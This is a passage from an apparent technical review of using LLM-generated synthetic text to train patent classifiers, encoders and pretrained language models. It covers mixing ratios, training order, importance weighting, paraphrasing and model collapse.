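For BERT-for-Patents, the score rises from 0.120 to 0.702 mostly because the classifier gets more training. Repetition alone accounts for 0.558 of the 0.582 gain. Without repetition, the 165 patents give the classifier at most 110 updates, during which a new output layer has to learn 64 labels from scratch. The repeated set contains each patent about 137 times, for a total of about 22,600 entries, and provides about 1,400 updates in a single pass.

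Two other results suggest that the original classifier was badly undertrained. Yousefiramandi and Cooney got a score of 0.483 from the same 165 patents by changing only the loss function, to one that gives more weight to labels the model gets wrong. With 781 real patents and the ordinary loss, five runs that differed only in their random seeds scored 0.018, 0.529, 0.000, 0.532 and 0.115, so how well the classifier trained depended heavily on the seed.

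The test with 781 patents had no control that duplicated patents to match the amount of training data, but simple word edits did nearly as well as an LLM. Four altered copies of each patent, made by swapping in synonyms and randomly inserting, moving and deleting words, gave a score of 0.750, compared with 0.758 for the best fully synthetic set.

The best mixture's advantage over repetition, 0.704 against 0.678, may be partly luck. The standard deviation between runs was about 0.018, with only three runs of each kind, and the best mixture was picked because it scored highest. The evidence for an advantage is stronger on rare labels. Macro F1, which counts every label equally, was 0.423 with repeated patents and 0.475 with the best synthetic set added, a difference larger than the variation between runs. This makes sense because 58 of the 64 labels have only two or three real examples, and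 repeating them adds no new ways of describing the same device.

In Yousefiramandi and Cooney's results, the repeated real patents scored higher than purely synthetic text, at 0.678 against 0.290 for one classifier and 0.354 against 0.183 for the other. But in one passage they write that the real patents did worse, and they use this to argue that extra training can't be the only cause of the gain. In the abstract, they attribute the jump for BERT-for-Patents essentially to volume, which fits the scores.

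Synthetic text looks more useful with ModernBERT. Repetition raised the model's score by only 0.040, while the best mixture raised it by 0.205, so volume explains little of the gain. However, the original ModernBERT runs used fast, low-precision arithmetic, which proved unreliable when the researchers later repeated some of the runs on other machines. With full precision, the synthetic-only score was 0.274 instead of 0.183. The score for the 165 real patents fell to 0.091 with low precision on the new machines but returned to its published level with full precision. The order of the results probably stands, since 0.274 is still below 0.354, but the exact differences are uncertain.

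The experiment doesn't establish 20–30% as the best share of real text, although Yousefiramandi and Cooney present it as the optimum. In their main experiment, where real patents made up less than 1% of the training set, BERT-for-Patents did as well as with the best fixed-size mixture, and ModernBERT did better with every LLM (0.558 to 0.622, against 0.519). This is possibly because filling a quarter of a fixed-size set with copies of 165 patents leaves less room for varied synthetic text. The best mixture also varies in language-model pretraining. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), it was about 30% rephrased text and 70% ordinary web text, while in *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), the best synthetic share rose from about 12.5% to 25% when the model doubled in size.

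Comparing the two experiments also suggests that a very small amount of real text repairs most of the damage. BERT-for-Patents scored 0.290 when trained on synthetic text alone and 0.63 to 0.70, depending on the LLM, when the training set also included the 165 real patents. The comparison is rough because the synthetic texts in the two experiments may have differed.

Yousefiramandi and Cooney tuned all of these classifiers, including the "synthetic only" one, on a separate set of 2,050 real labelled patents. They used this set to decide when to stop training and how confident a classifier must be before it assigns each label. A developer with only 165 labelled patents would have to set some of them aside for these decisions, and would probably get lower scores.

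### Mixing real and synthetic pairs for an encoder

Yousefiramandi and Cooney also fine-tuned the encoder Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B on a blend of real and synthetic pairs and ran the same retrieval test, on which training with synthetic pairs alone had lowered the score. The table shows nDCG@10, which was 0.783 before fine-tuning.

| Source of the pairs | All 9,566 real patents | 165 real patents |
|---|---|---|
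| Real only | 0.868 | not tested |
| Synthetic only | 0.756 | 0.706 |
| Real and synthetic | 0.869 | 0.776 |

With the full real set, the blend did as well as real pairs alone, so the synthetic pairs no longer did harm but didn't help. The average reciprocal rank of the first relevant patent was also almost the same, at 0.904 for the blend and 0.908 for real pairs alone.

In the scarce setting, blending in real text recovered 0.070 of the 0.077 points lost by training on synthetic pairs. The encoder still did slightly worse than before fine-tuning, so a developer in this position would have done better not to fine-tune it. The average reciprocal rank fell more, from 0.880 before fine-tuning to 0.860 after it.

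Real pairs must have been a small or repetitive part of this blend, because each fine-tuning run used roughly 100,000 pairs and the 165 real patents can form at most 13,530 different ones. Of those, only pairs that share a label count as matches. Without a run on real pairs alone, it is unclear whether the synthetic pairs were still limiting the encoder's performance or there were too few real patents.

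In *Understanding the Influence of Synthetic Data for Text Embedders*, adding synthetic data to a large real set improved general-purpose encoders. The LLM supplied tasks that the real data didn't include, and the test was broad enough for training on those tasks to raise the score. The synthetic patents, however, covered the same 64 labels as the real ones, so they added little new information once the encoder had 95,000 real pairs.

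In the averaging example, giving a biased source too much weight always spoils the average, because one number has to serve for both sources. An encoder, however, can usually distinguish synthetic text from real text, so it can learn something slightly wrong about one without applying it to the other. This may explain the full-data result, in which the synthetic pairs did no harm once there were enough real ones.

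### Synthetic text first, or everything shuffled?

A developer can shuffle real and synthetic examples together or train on one kind and then the other. Li and Zou (2026), in *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, compare the two for a simple model that passes through its data once. In their setup, real and synthetic examples have the same distribution of inputs, but their labels follow different linear rules. Let $p$ be the synthetic share and $\delta$ the difference between the two rules. When the data are shuffled, the model's excess error on real data doesn't fall to zero however much data it sees. It approaches a floor of the order of

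$$p^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta^\top x)^2\big]$$

where the expectation is the average squared difference between the two rules' predictions.

For example, suppose the real rule is $y=2x$, the synthetic rule is $y=3x$ and 70% of the examples are synthetic. The model settles on a slope of 2.7, the weighted average, and its slope keeps a squared error of 0.7² = 0.49. Reducing the synthetic share to 30% lowers this to 0.09. (Li and Zou call the floor "strong model collapse", although it needs only one round of generated data.)

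If the model trains on all the synthetic data first and the real data afterwards, there is no such floor. The first stage moves the slope towards 3, and the second moves it back towards 2. More real data brings it closer to 2. The synthetic data affect only where the second stage starts.

Li and Zou also work out when that starting point is better than the original one. In one dimension, with a starting slope of $w_0$, a true slope of $\theta$ and $M$ synthetic examples whose labels have noise of variance $\sigma_2^2$, the synthetic stage helps exactly when

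$$\delta^2+\frac{\sigma_2^2}{M}<(w_0-\theta)^2$$

A model that starts at 0 is 2 away from the true slope, so synthetic data that lead it to 3, which is 1 away, improve it if there are enough of them to average out the noise. A model that starts at 2.5 is 0.5 away, and the same data make it worse no matter how many there are. This matches the embedding experiments, where synthetic text improved a bare pretrained network and harmed a finished encoder. In the formula, each subsequent step of training on real text shrinks the benefit or the harm.

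Training on synthetic data first also worked better than shuffling in neural networks. On small photographs with labels from a weak model, performance levelled off with shuffled training but kept improving when the synthetic labels came first. A small language model trained on shuffled real and generated text did worse than one trained only on real text, but the gap narrowed when the generated text came first. When Li and Zou made the generated text nearly random, however, training on it first still did harm, even after the later training on real text.

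Yousefiramandi and Cooney compared four ways of ordering real and synthetic patents in training, using either 165 or 1,409 real ones: shuffled, synthetic then real, real then synthetic, and alternating blocks of each. Shuffling gave the best results for both classifiers. Training on real patents and then synthetic ones worked very badly, with ModernBERT scoring only 0.06 with 165 real patents. Alternating blocks made BERT-for-Patents's scores vary widely between runs, with a standard deviation of more than 0.17.

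The two studies agree that finishing on synthetic data is the worst order. The linear model should do worst with this order because whichever data comes last pulls it towards the rule that data follows. The studies disagree only about whether to shuffle the real and synthetic data or to finish on real data, and several differences between them could explain that.

The most obvious explanation is that the training on real text may have been too short to undo the effects of the synthetic text. The theory describes what happens as the amount of real data grows without limit. In the patent study, the final stage, on real patents, consisted of five passes at half the usual learning rate. With 165 patents, that is about 55 updates, after thousands on synthetic text. Even 1,409 patents give only about 445 updates.

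In the theory, too, shuffling works better when data are scarce. Under shuffling, both kinds of data help average out noise, as in the example with 25 measurements. When the synthetic data come first, the remaining noise depends mainly on the amount of real data. The error floor becomes the larger problem only once the noise is small.

The floor exists because the two sources give conflicting labels to the same inputs, so the model can't fully fit both. Synthetic patents differ from real ones in length and genre, so a classifier can learn from both with less conflict. In practice, classifiers are also trained on the same data many times, while the theory covers a single pass.

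In another experiment, Yousefiramandi and Cooney did get good results from training on synthetic text first. ModernBERT scored 0.787 after training on paraphrased patents and then on 1,000 real ones, compared with 0.489 after training on the 1,000 real ones alone. But the paraphrases came from the full collection of 9,566 patents, so they indirectly gave the classifier the content of thousands more real patents. The comparison shows that the paraphrases helped, but not whether it mattered that they came first.

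### Giving some examples more weight

A developer can also change how much each example counts instead of changing the order. The simplest method is to fix the share of real examples in every batch. In *Understanding Trade offs When Conditioning Synthetic Data* (2025), a study of object detection in images, each item in a batch was equally likely to be real or synthetic, although there were ten synthetic images for every real one. Additional synthetic images added variety without reducing the influence of the real ones, and detection kept improving as the synthetic set grew. For regression, *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (2025) gives formulas for the best weight on each source, which depends on the noise and on the number of features relative to examples.

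Importance weighting goes further and weights each example separately. If $P$ is the distribution of real examples, $Q$ that of synthetic ones and $\ell$ the loss on an example, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}\!\left[\frac{P(x,y)}{Q(x,y)}\,\ell(x,y)\right]=\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\ell(x,y)\big]$$

Training on synthetic examples with these weights therefore minimises the same average loss as training on real ones, as long as the LLM sometimes produces every kind of example that occurs in real data. If it never writes posts full of typos, for example, weighting can't add them to the training data.

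The weight is the product of two ratios, $P(x)/Q(x)$ for the text and $P(y\mid x)/Q(y\mid x)$ for the label. Kuo, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All LLM-Generated Data Are Equal*, assume that good prompts make the first ratio close to 1, and they estimate only the second. They train one classifier, $\hat P'$, on 200 to 400 real examples and another, $\hat Q$, on the synthetic ones. Their IMP-Loss then trains the final classifier $\hat P_\theta$ on the synthetic data with

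$$L_{\text{IMP}}=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\hat P'(y_i\mid x_i)}{\hat Q(y_i\mid x_i)}\,\log\hat P_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$$

Suppose an LLM wrote a lukewarm review to fit the label "positive". If the classifier trained on synthetic text gives that label a probability of 0.9 and the one trained on real text gives it 0.3, the review gets a weight of 1/3. If the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.8 instead, the weight is 2. A related method, DIMP-Loss, replaces the synthetic-text classifier $\hat Q$ with the current version of the classifier being trained. An example's weight therefore falls as the classifier learns it, and not having to train $\hat Q$ saves compute.

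Kuo and colleagues tested both on financial sentiment, irony in tweets and MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. GPT-3.5 wrote the synthetic examples, and the classifiers were BERT models. The table shows accuracy.

| Training data and loss | Financial | Irony | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small real set, ordinary loss | 78.1 | 62.5 | 73.2 |
| Synthetic, ordinary loss | 77.4 | 76.9 | 72.0 |
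| Synthetic, IMP-Loss | 82.1 | 81.9 | 75.8 |
| Synthetic, DIMP-Loss | 82.7 | 78.4 | 75.8 |
| Large real set, ordinary loss | 84.7 | 68.8 | 80.9 |

Both methods beat the ordinary loss on all three tasks. They closed more than half the gap between training on synthetic text and training on the large real set on financial sentiment, and a little under half on MRPC. Most of the improvement seems to come from checking labels against real data. Without the denominator, which gives unfamiliar examples more weight, accuracy on financial sentiment was still 81.4. The main comparison doesn't include training on the small real set and the synthetic set together, so it can't show whether weighting is a better use of those few hundred real examples.

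The weak point of IMP-Loss is its assumption that $P(x)/Q(x)$ is close to 1. This is rarely true, because simple classifiers can usually tell LLM text from human text. IMP-Loss can reduce the influence of a badly labelled review, but it doesn't correct for a set in which every review is too polished.

A classifier that separates real from synthetic text can estimate the missing ratio. If it was trained on equal numbers of each and gives a text probability $D(x)$ of being real, the estimated ratio is $D(x)/(1-D(x))$. Yousefiramandi and Cooney tried a cruder version, keeping only the synthetic patents whose probability of being real exceeded 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. None of these filters beat using all the synthetic patents. With 165 real patents, the filter removed synthetic text needed for training, and with the full real set there was little room for improvement.

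Importance weighting can also lose its effect in large networks. Kuo and colleagues cite earlier work that found it much less effective in deep networks than in linear models. A network that can fit all its training examples will eventually fit them all whatever the weights, unless training stops early.

These weighting experiments used classifiers and image detectors. In contrastive training, each text in a batch also serves as a non-match for the other queries, so giving a synthetic pair a low weight reduces its influence as a match but not as a non-match. A developer would have to weight the two roles separately.

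## Is rewriting human text safer than generating new text?

Rewriting is safer in one respect, because the LLM starts from a real subject, real facts and usually a correct label. But the rewrites cover only what their sources cover, and they still have the LLM's style. In the largest experiments, which tested language model pretraining, a mixture of rewritten and original text usually worked better than rewritten text alone.

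### What a rewrite keeps and what it replaces

In the patent study, Yousefiramandi and Cooney had each LLM rewrite every patent three times, asking for minor, moderate and then significant changes. A good rewrite of a patent on cochlear implants still describes the same implant and belongs in the same category. But it replaces the original vocabulary and sentence rhythm with those typical of the LLM, and removes any typing errors.

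*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* gives an example of how rewriting can introduce errors. The LLM Mistral-7B rewrote a shop's page about an intercooler for old Porsches. Its encyclopedia-style version kept the figures and model years, dropped the page's menu text and added a sentence of praise. Its question-and-answer version was worse because it changed the page's meaning. On the page, "bolts in stock location" means that the part attaches where the original did, but the LLM turned the phrase into a question about where to install the bolts. It also gave "100% more cooling area than the stock unit" as the cooling area of the stock unit. An encoder trained on these questions and answers would learn from badly matched pairs.

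A text's label usually still fits after paraphrasing, but it may be less obvious than in text that an LLM wrote to fit a given label. LLM judges rated the fit between text and labels at 3.8 to 3.9 out of 5 for the paraphrased patents and 4.6 to 4.9 for the fully synthetic ones. The lower ratings don't necessarily mean that the paraphrases were mislabelled, because real patents don't always make their categories clear in the title, abstract and first claim. Yousefiramandi and Cooney report no ratings of the original patents for comparison.

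A paraphrase also can't add subjects that its source lacks. Suppose a researcher has $n$ sources and $k$ rewrites of each, and wants to estimate the average of some property of the texts. If the property varies between sources with variance $\sigma_b^2$ and between rewrites of one source with variance $\sigma_w^2$, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{nk}$$

More rewrites shrink only the second term. With $\rho=\sigma_b^2/(\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2)$, the $nk$ rewrites are worth as much as

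$$\frac{nk}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent texts. If $\rho$ is 0.8 and there are 165 sources, three rewrites of each are worth about 190 independent texts. A hundred rewrites of each are worth about 206, and further rewrites add almost nothing. A classifier may gain more than this, because it can also learn from the rewrites which changes of wording don't affect the label. Full synthesis isn't tied to the 165 sources in the same way, although the LLM's own habits limit its variety.

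### Why did paraphrasing 165 patents fail?

The paraphrases had a lower discrepancy from the real patents (0.028) than the fully synthetic text did (0.071). Some of that difference is to be expected, because the reference set apparently consisted of the same patents that the LLMs had rewritten. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that the paraphrases were close to patents in general.

Yet with 165 sources, the BERT-for-Patents classifier's micro F1 fell steadily from 0.136 with a tenth of the paraphrases in its training set to zero with all of them. Yousefiramandi and Cooney conclude that paraphrasing exhausts the diversity of the source documents, while full synthesis continues to add new material.

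Another experiment in the same paper counts against this explanation. It reproduced AugGPT, an earlier method that has an LLM reword each example many times, by having Qwen3-4B rewrite each of the 165 patents 100 times. The classifier's micro F1 rose to 0.673. If the patents had been exhausted after about 410 paraphrases, another 16,000 shouldn't have helped. The table shows micro F1 for different additions to the 165 patents.

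| Added to the 165 patents | Total texts | BERT-for-Patents | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 165 | 0.120 | 0.314 |
| One back-translation of each | 330 | 0.182 | 0.371 |
| About 410 paraphrases | about 575 | 0.000 | 0.323–0.347 |
| Four word-edited copies of each | 825 | 0.354 | 0.392 |
| 100 LLM rewrites of each | 16,633 | 0.673 | 0.505 |
| Repeats of the same patents | 22,630 | 0.678 | 0.354 |
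| Best fully synthetic set | over 22,000 | 0.702 | 0.622 |

Too little training, the cause suggested earlier, is more likely, but it doesn't by itself explain why training on 575 texts gave worse results than training on 165. Most of the 64 labels apply to very few patents, so a new classifier can first reduce its error by lowering the probability of every label. If all the probabilities fall below the thresholds for assigning a label, the classifier assigns none and its F1 is zero. It learns to tell the labels apart only with more training. The 165 patents alone allow at most 110 updates, which may be too few to reach the stage where the classifier assigns no labels, while the paraphrased sets allow about 360. Training also stopped early if validation results didn't improve for three passes, which could have ended runs at that stage.

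Two other results fit this account. One of the five runs on 781 real patents, with no LLM text, also scored exactly zero. With the word-edited copies, which allow about 620 updates, two runs scored about 0.51 and the third about 0.05. Classifiers with a few hundred updates seem to fail or succeed largely by chance. The paper doesn't include a direct test, which would repeat the 410 paraphrases and their sources until the set was as large as the one with 100 rewrites of each patent.

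The limited variety of the source texts still matters. For BERT-for-Patents, training on 100 different rewrites of each patent gave no measurable benefit over exact repeats (0.673 against 0.678). ModernBERT scored 0.354 with repeats, 0.505 with rewrites and 0.622 with the best fully synthetic set, which suggests that new wording helped and new content helped more. The gap between repeats and rewrites is uncertain, because only the rewrite run of these three seems to have used higher-precision arithmetic, and precision affected ModernBERT's scores elsewhere in the study.

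A third classifier gives the best evidence that paraphrasing a few sources can do harm. Yousefiramandi and Cooney fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, to write out a patent's labels. It scored 0.266 with the 165 patents alone and 0.177 to 0.218 when they added any of the seven paraphrased sets. But three of the seven fully synthetic sets also lowered its score, so the harm wasn't specific to paraphrases.

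### More sources and cheaper methods

With 781 source patents, paraphrasing worked well for BERT-for-Patents. Its micro F1 was at least 0.754 with all seven paraphrased sets and ranged from 0.733 to 0.758 with the fully synthetic ones. The best paraphrased set gave 0.763, the highest score at that size. The paraphrased sets contained at most 2,343 new texts, so the classifier didn't need tens of thousands to reach these scores. ModernBERT still did better with full synthesis, scoring 0.714 to 0.734, compared with 0.637 to 0.684 with paraphrases.

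Paraphrasing also helped on a second collection, of scientific abstracts with 336 possible labels. In the scarcest setting, with 652 real abstracts, ModernBERT's micro F1 was 0.309 with real text alone, 0.462 with paraphrases and 0.496 with full synthesis. The two methods differed more in macro F1, which rose from 0.003 to 0.018 with paraphrases and to 0.091 with full synthesis. This gap is expected given the limit on variety, since a label with two real examples has only two texts to rewrite.

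Word edits and back-translation can reword a text with less computing than an LLM needs. Word edits, such as swapping in synonyms, make the text clumsier but leave most of the human wording in place. Back-translation uses a translation model to turn the text into another language, in this case German, and back. For the 165 patents, word edits took about three minutes on an ordinary processor, and back-translation took about 30 minutes on a high-end graphics chip. The 16,500 LLM rewrites took 45 minutes on the same kind of chip, so LLM rewriting takes little extra computing time at this scale.

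With 781 patents, word edits and back-translation worked nearly as well as LLM paraphrasing. BERT-for-Patents scored 0.750 with word edits and 0.730 with back-translation. ModernBERT scored 0.634 and 0.648, about the same as it did with the weaker sets of LLM paraphrases. Much of the benefit of paraphrasing therefore seems to come from training longer on slightly varied copies of human text, which doesn't require an LLM.

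### Rewritten web pages in language-model pretraining

Pretraining studies use far more text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, a study by researchers at Meta and elsewhere, trained over 1,000 language models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on web pages, LLM-written text and mixtures of the two. Mistral-7B rewrote some web pages in the style of Wikipedia and others as questions and answers. It also wrote textbooks. For each one, it drafted a ten-chapter outline from a web page, then wrote each chapter from the outline alone. The study measured the trained models' loss on human-written text from many fields. Loss is the average negative log probability that a model gives to the next token.

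Rewritten pages alone were no better than ordinary web pages, and synthetic textbooks alone were notably worse. Mixtures did better than either kind of synthetic text alone. With large amounts of data, a mixture of one-third rewritten pages and two-thirds ordinary pages reached a given loss 5 to 10 times faster than ordinary pages alone. A mixture with one-third textbooks became better than ordinary pages after about 20 billion tokens, but one with two-thirds textbooks remained worse.

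This is the most direct comparison of rewriting with full synthesis, because the same LLM produced both from the same collection of pages. It favours rewriting, although the textbooks also differed in genre from most of the test text. Part of the gain may come from tidying, since the web pages were unfiltered and the LLM removed menus and other clutter. A comparison with well-filtered human pages would show how much of the gain remains.

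The researchers then varied the proportions more finely. The best share of Wikipedia-style text was about 30% at every scale they tried. For question-and-answer text, it fell from about 50% to 30% as the models and datasets grew. For textbooks, it was often below 5% in small experiments and rose with scale. The 30% figure is approximate because the proportions in this search jump from 20% to 50%.

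Similarity to the test text didn't explain the results. Ordinary web pages had the word frequencies closest to those of the test sets, yet the mixtures gave lower loss. Larger LLMs didn't always write better training text. Rewrites by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model were more useful than those by a 3-billion-parameter one. Compared with the 8-billion-parameter model's rewrites, those by a 70-billion-parameter model were no more useful in question-and-answer format and less useful in Wikipedia style.

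### What the original text still adds

In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) tested rewritten text both alone and mixed with human-written text. They had an LLM rewrite educational web pages in four formats, then trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens and averaged their scores on 12 benchmarks. Models trained on the original pages averaged 11.82, and those trained on DCLM, a stronger collection of filtered web text, averaged 13.77.

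| Format of the rewrites | Rewrites only | Half rewrites, half web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Frequently asked questions | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

Adding web pages to the rewrites improved scores in every format, though barely for the mathematics problems. Most of the improvement came on tests of everyday language and common sense, such as choosing a plausible continuation of a scene. Rewrites alone still scored higher than the pages they came from in all four formats. That is a better result for purely synthetic text than in the Meta experiments, though the measures differ. Niklaus and colleagues acknowledge that many benchmarks consist of questions, and that training on text written as questions or worked problems may prepare a model for that format without improving its understanding of ordinary prose.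 Plain restatement in the style of Wikipedia, mixed half and half with web pages, scored only 13.14.

The quality of the sources also limited the result. When the researchers made tutorials from low-quality pages and mixed them with more low-quality pages, the score was 9.63, compared with 14.30 when both halves came from high-quality pages. Mixing the same tutorials with high-quality pages raised the score to 12.99.

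Even rewrites of millions of different pages can become uniform if the LLM follows a template. When Niklaus and colleagues asked Qwen3 for mathematics problems, 7,619 of 10,000 outputs began with "Problem:". SmolLM2 followed instructions less closely and, in a smaller sample, left about a third of its solutions incomplete. But its rewrites varied more in their openings and lengths, and models trained on them performed better. The researchers attribute this to the variety, though SmolLM2's own training on rewriting tasks may also have contributed.

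Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, trained a model with 300 million parameters on only 200 million tokens of real web text. They first tuned the training settings and the number of times the text was repeated, which gave a loss of 3.55 on new web text. They then added Wikipedia-style rewrites by Llama 3.1 8B. Loss fell as the number of rewrites per document grew, and levelled off at 3.41 with about 32. This is better evidence for rewriting than the BERT-for-Patents result, because the rewrites outperformed well-tuned repetition. The researchers estimate that the rewrites lowered loss as much as having 1.48 times as much real text would.

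The paper also tests "megadocs", each made by joining all the rewrites of a document into one long text. A model trained only on real text had a loss of 3.55. With two rewrites per document, a model trained on megadocs without the real data had a loss of 3.521, and adding the real data lowered it to 3.456. Kim and colleagues attribute 70% of the total improvement to the real data, because adding it produced 0.065 of the 0.094 drop. That share depends on the order of the comparison, since adding the megadocs to the real text accounts for the whole 0.094. The two kinds of text were more useful together than either was alone, so there is no unique way to divide the improvement between them.

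These experiments compared synthetic shares of 50%, 75% and 90%. The best share was 75% when the rewrites stayed separate. For megadocs, it was 75% with up to 16 rewrites per document and 90% with 32. Niklaus and colleagues found the best results at 60–80%, and the Meta researchers at about 30%. The best share in the megadocs study was probably high because real text was scarce, as in the averaging example, where a biased source should get more weight when real measurements are few. The other two studies had plenty of web text, but one judged models by benchmark scores and the other by loss. Developers therefore can't treat any of these percentages as a general rule.

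### Moving further from the source

An LLM can also use a human text as a starting point for a new one. In *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) paired similar documents from a web collection and trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write one document in each pair given the other. The model had learned only from that collection, so it couldn't pass on knowledge from a stronger LLM. Given a review of San Diego coffeehouses, it wrote new texts that included an essay on espresso machines.

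One model trained on 10 billion real tokens repeated 20 times averaged 47.66% accuracy on question-answering tests. Another, trained for equally long on the same real tokens and 75 billion synthetic ones, scored 2.32 points higher. Twenty times as much unique real text would have raised accuracy by 5.54 points over the first model, so the synthetic text provided 42% of that gain. In a larger experiment with 50 billion real tokens, it provided about 48%.

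The extra freedom led to more errors. In the smaller experiment, 15.1% of the synthetic documents contained factual errors, compared with 1.8% of real ones, and 25.6% strayed from the subject of their source. In the larger experiment, these rates fell to 8.7% and 7.8%. In the coffeehouse example, the reviewer had criticised the baristas at Café Lestat, but one of the synthetic texts called the café the best in the city. Yang and colleagues didn't train a model on close paraphrases for comparison, so the results don't show whether the added variety was worth the added errors.

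### What carries over to embeddings

None of the pretraining studies trained an encoder for search or similarity. A lower loss shows that a model predicts text better, but it doesn't show that the model places similar texts closer together. These results may still matter indirectly, because most encoders start from a pretrained language model, and the studies suggest that rewritten text needn't make that model worse when real text accompanies it. The best proportions of rewritten and real text probably don't apply to contrastive training, which uses pairs of texts, because the effect of a rewrite depends on its place in the pair.

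If an encoder is trained to match a human passage with its LLM rewrite, it learns that human and LLM wording can have the same meaning, which may make it less sensitive to style. But if all the matches are rewrites and the non-matches are human passages, the encoder can tell them apart by style alone, the shortcut described earlier.

Many rewrites of few sources also cause a problem that next-token prediction doesn't have, because a query's in-batch negatives can include other rewrites of its own source. With $n$ equally common sources and randomly drawn batches of $B$ pairs, each query has about $(B-1)/n$ such false negatives. For 165 patents and batches of 1,024, that is about six per query. Training would then push apart texts with the same meaning, unless the developer put rewrites of the same source in different batches.

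In the closest test on encoders, Xion and Nejdl found that training on rewrites instead of the human originals shifted encoders towards favouring LLM text. Rewriting can therefore change what an encoder favours even when the subjects and facts stay the same.

Yousefiramandi and Cooney tested paraphrases in a search index but report no separate results for an encoder fine-tuned on them. When paraphrases replaced half the real patents in the index, nDCG@10 fell by 0.037, half the loss with fully synthetic texts. This suggests that paraphrases do less harm, but the result is hard to interpret. About 410 paraphrases can't fill half an index of 13,667 patents, and the paper doesn't explain where the rest came from. The encoder also stayed fixed, so to compare the two methods as training data, researchers would need to fine-tune the same encoder on equal numbers of real, paraphrased and fully synthetic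 pairs from the same sources, then test all three versions on human text.

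## What does research on model collapse add?

Model collapse happens when developers train generative models in successive rounds, each on the output of earlier models. The models lose rare content first, then variety in general. Keeping the original data in the training set prevents the worst of this loss. Fine-tuning an encoder on LLM-written text is a single round, because the encoder produces no text that could train its successor. Some findings about collapse still apply, mainly those on rare cases and on synthetic data with a constant error.

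### The loop and the single round

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), the founding paper on model collapse, describes a loop in which a developer trains a model on real data, generates a dataset with it, trains a second model on that dataset, and so on. In early collapse, the models lose information about the rare cases in the tails of the distribution. In late collapse, they converge on a distribution that barely resembles the original, often with much less variance.

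Research on model collapse identifies three sources of error. A finite sample misses some of what its source can produce. A model may be unable to represent the true distribution, as when someone fits one bell curve to data with two humps. The training procedure may also fail to find the best model available. All three occur even in a single round of training, but when each model trains on the previous one's output, it also learns its predecessor's errors and adds its own. Errors don't accumulate this way when a developer trains fifty encoders on text from one LLM, because that LLM's text doesn't get worse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) similarly treats the traits that one model picks up from another's output in a single round as a separate phenomenon.

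### Why variance shrinks

The simplest case is a model with only two numbers to learn, the mean and variance of a normal distribution. In each round, the developer draws $n$ values from the current model and fits a new one. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance from the sample mean:

$$\hat\sigma^2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar x)^2$$

The sample mean $\bar x$ always fits the sample at least as well as the true mean $\mu$ does, so this estimate tends to be too small. For any sample,

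$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\mu)^2=\hat\sigma^2+(\bar x-\mu)^2$$

On average, the left side is $\sigma^2$ and the last term is $\sigma^2/n$, so the expected value of $\hat\sigma^2$ is $(1-1/n)\sigma^2$. The next round starts from the estimate and shrinks it by the same factor. After $t$ rounds,

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2]=\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)^t\sigma_0^2$$

With 100 values per round, 100 rounds leave 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37% of the original variance.

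The median run loses even more, keeping only about 13% of its variance. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor, and a few runs in which the variance happens to grow raise the average above the median.

Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ removes the bias and keeps the average variance constant, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1. To see why, suppose a variance is equally likely to rise or fall by half each round. Its average doesn't change, but one rise and one fall leave it at 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of its original size. With 100 values per round, the median run keeps about 36% of its original variance after 100 rounds, even with the unbiased estimate.

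### Why rare cases go first

If a topic makes up a share $q$ of a model's output, a sample of $M$ texts misses it with probability $(1-q)^M$. A topic with a share of 1 in 1,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from 1,000 texts, while one with a share of 1 in 100 has a chance of about 0.004%. If the next model copies the proportions in its sample, a missing topic gets a probability of zero and can never return. Neural language models rarely give anything a probability of exactly zero, so they may still produce a missing topic.

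Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculated that the number of rounds before such a model forgets a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original corpus. A word that occurred 10 times therefore disappears in about a tenth as many rounds as one that occurred 100 times.

Total collapse, with only one item left, takes far longer. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that the expected number of rounds is proportional to the size of the dataset times its entropy, a measure of its variety. They calculate that with about a quadrillion tokens of public text, people could train trillions of successive models before noticing this collapse. But long before that, the result on forgetting implies that a word with only a few occurrences disappears within a few rounds, however large the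 corpus is.

### The founding language-model experiment

Shumailov and colleagues tested the loop on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, then had it continue each 64-token block of the training set with another 64 tokens. These continuations became the next model's training set, which was the same size as the original. They repeated this for nine rounds of generated data and ran the experiment five times.

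Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered the model's perplexity on real test text from 115 to 34, where lower perplexity means better predictions. Models trained on generated text, with no real text kept, scored 20 to 28 points higher. When each round kept a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly. The generated text also got worse. Given a passage about church towers, the ninth-round model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

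Models fine-tuned without real data did worse than those fine-tuned on real text, but still much better than OPT-125m had before fine-tuning.

The models generated text with beam search, which probably made the decline worse because it looks for the most probable continuation and so avoids unusual wording from the first round onward. The researchers suspected that repeated phrases were causing the decline, so they penalised repetition, but this doubled the perplexity.

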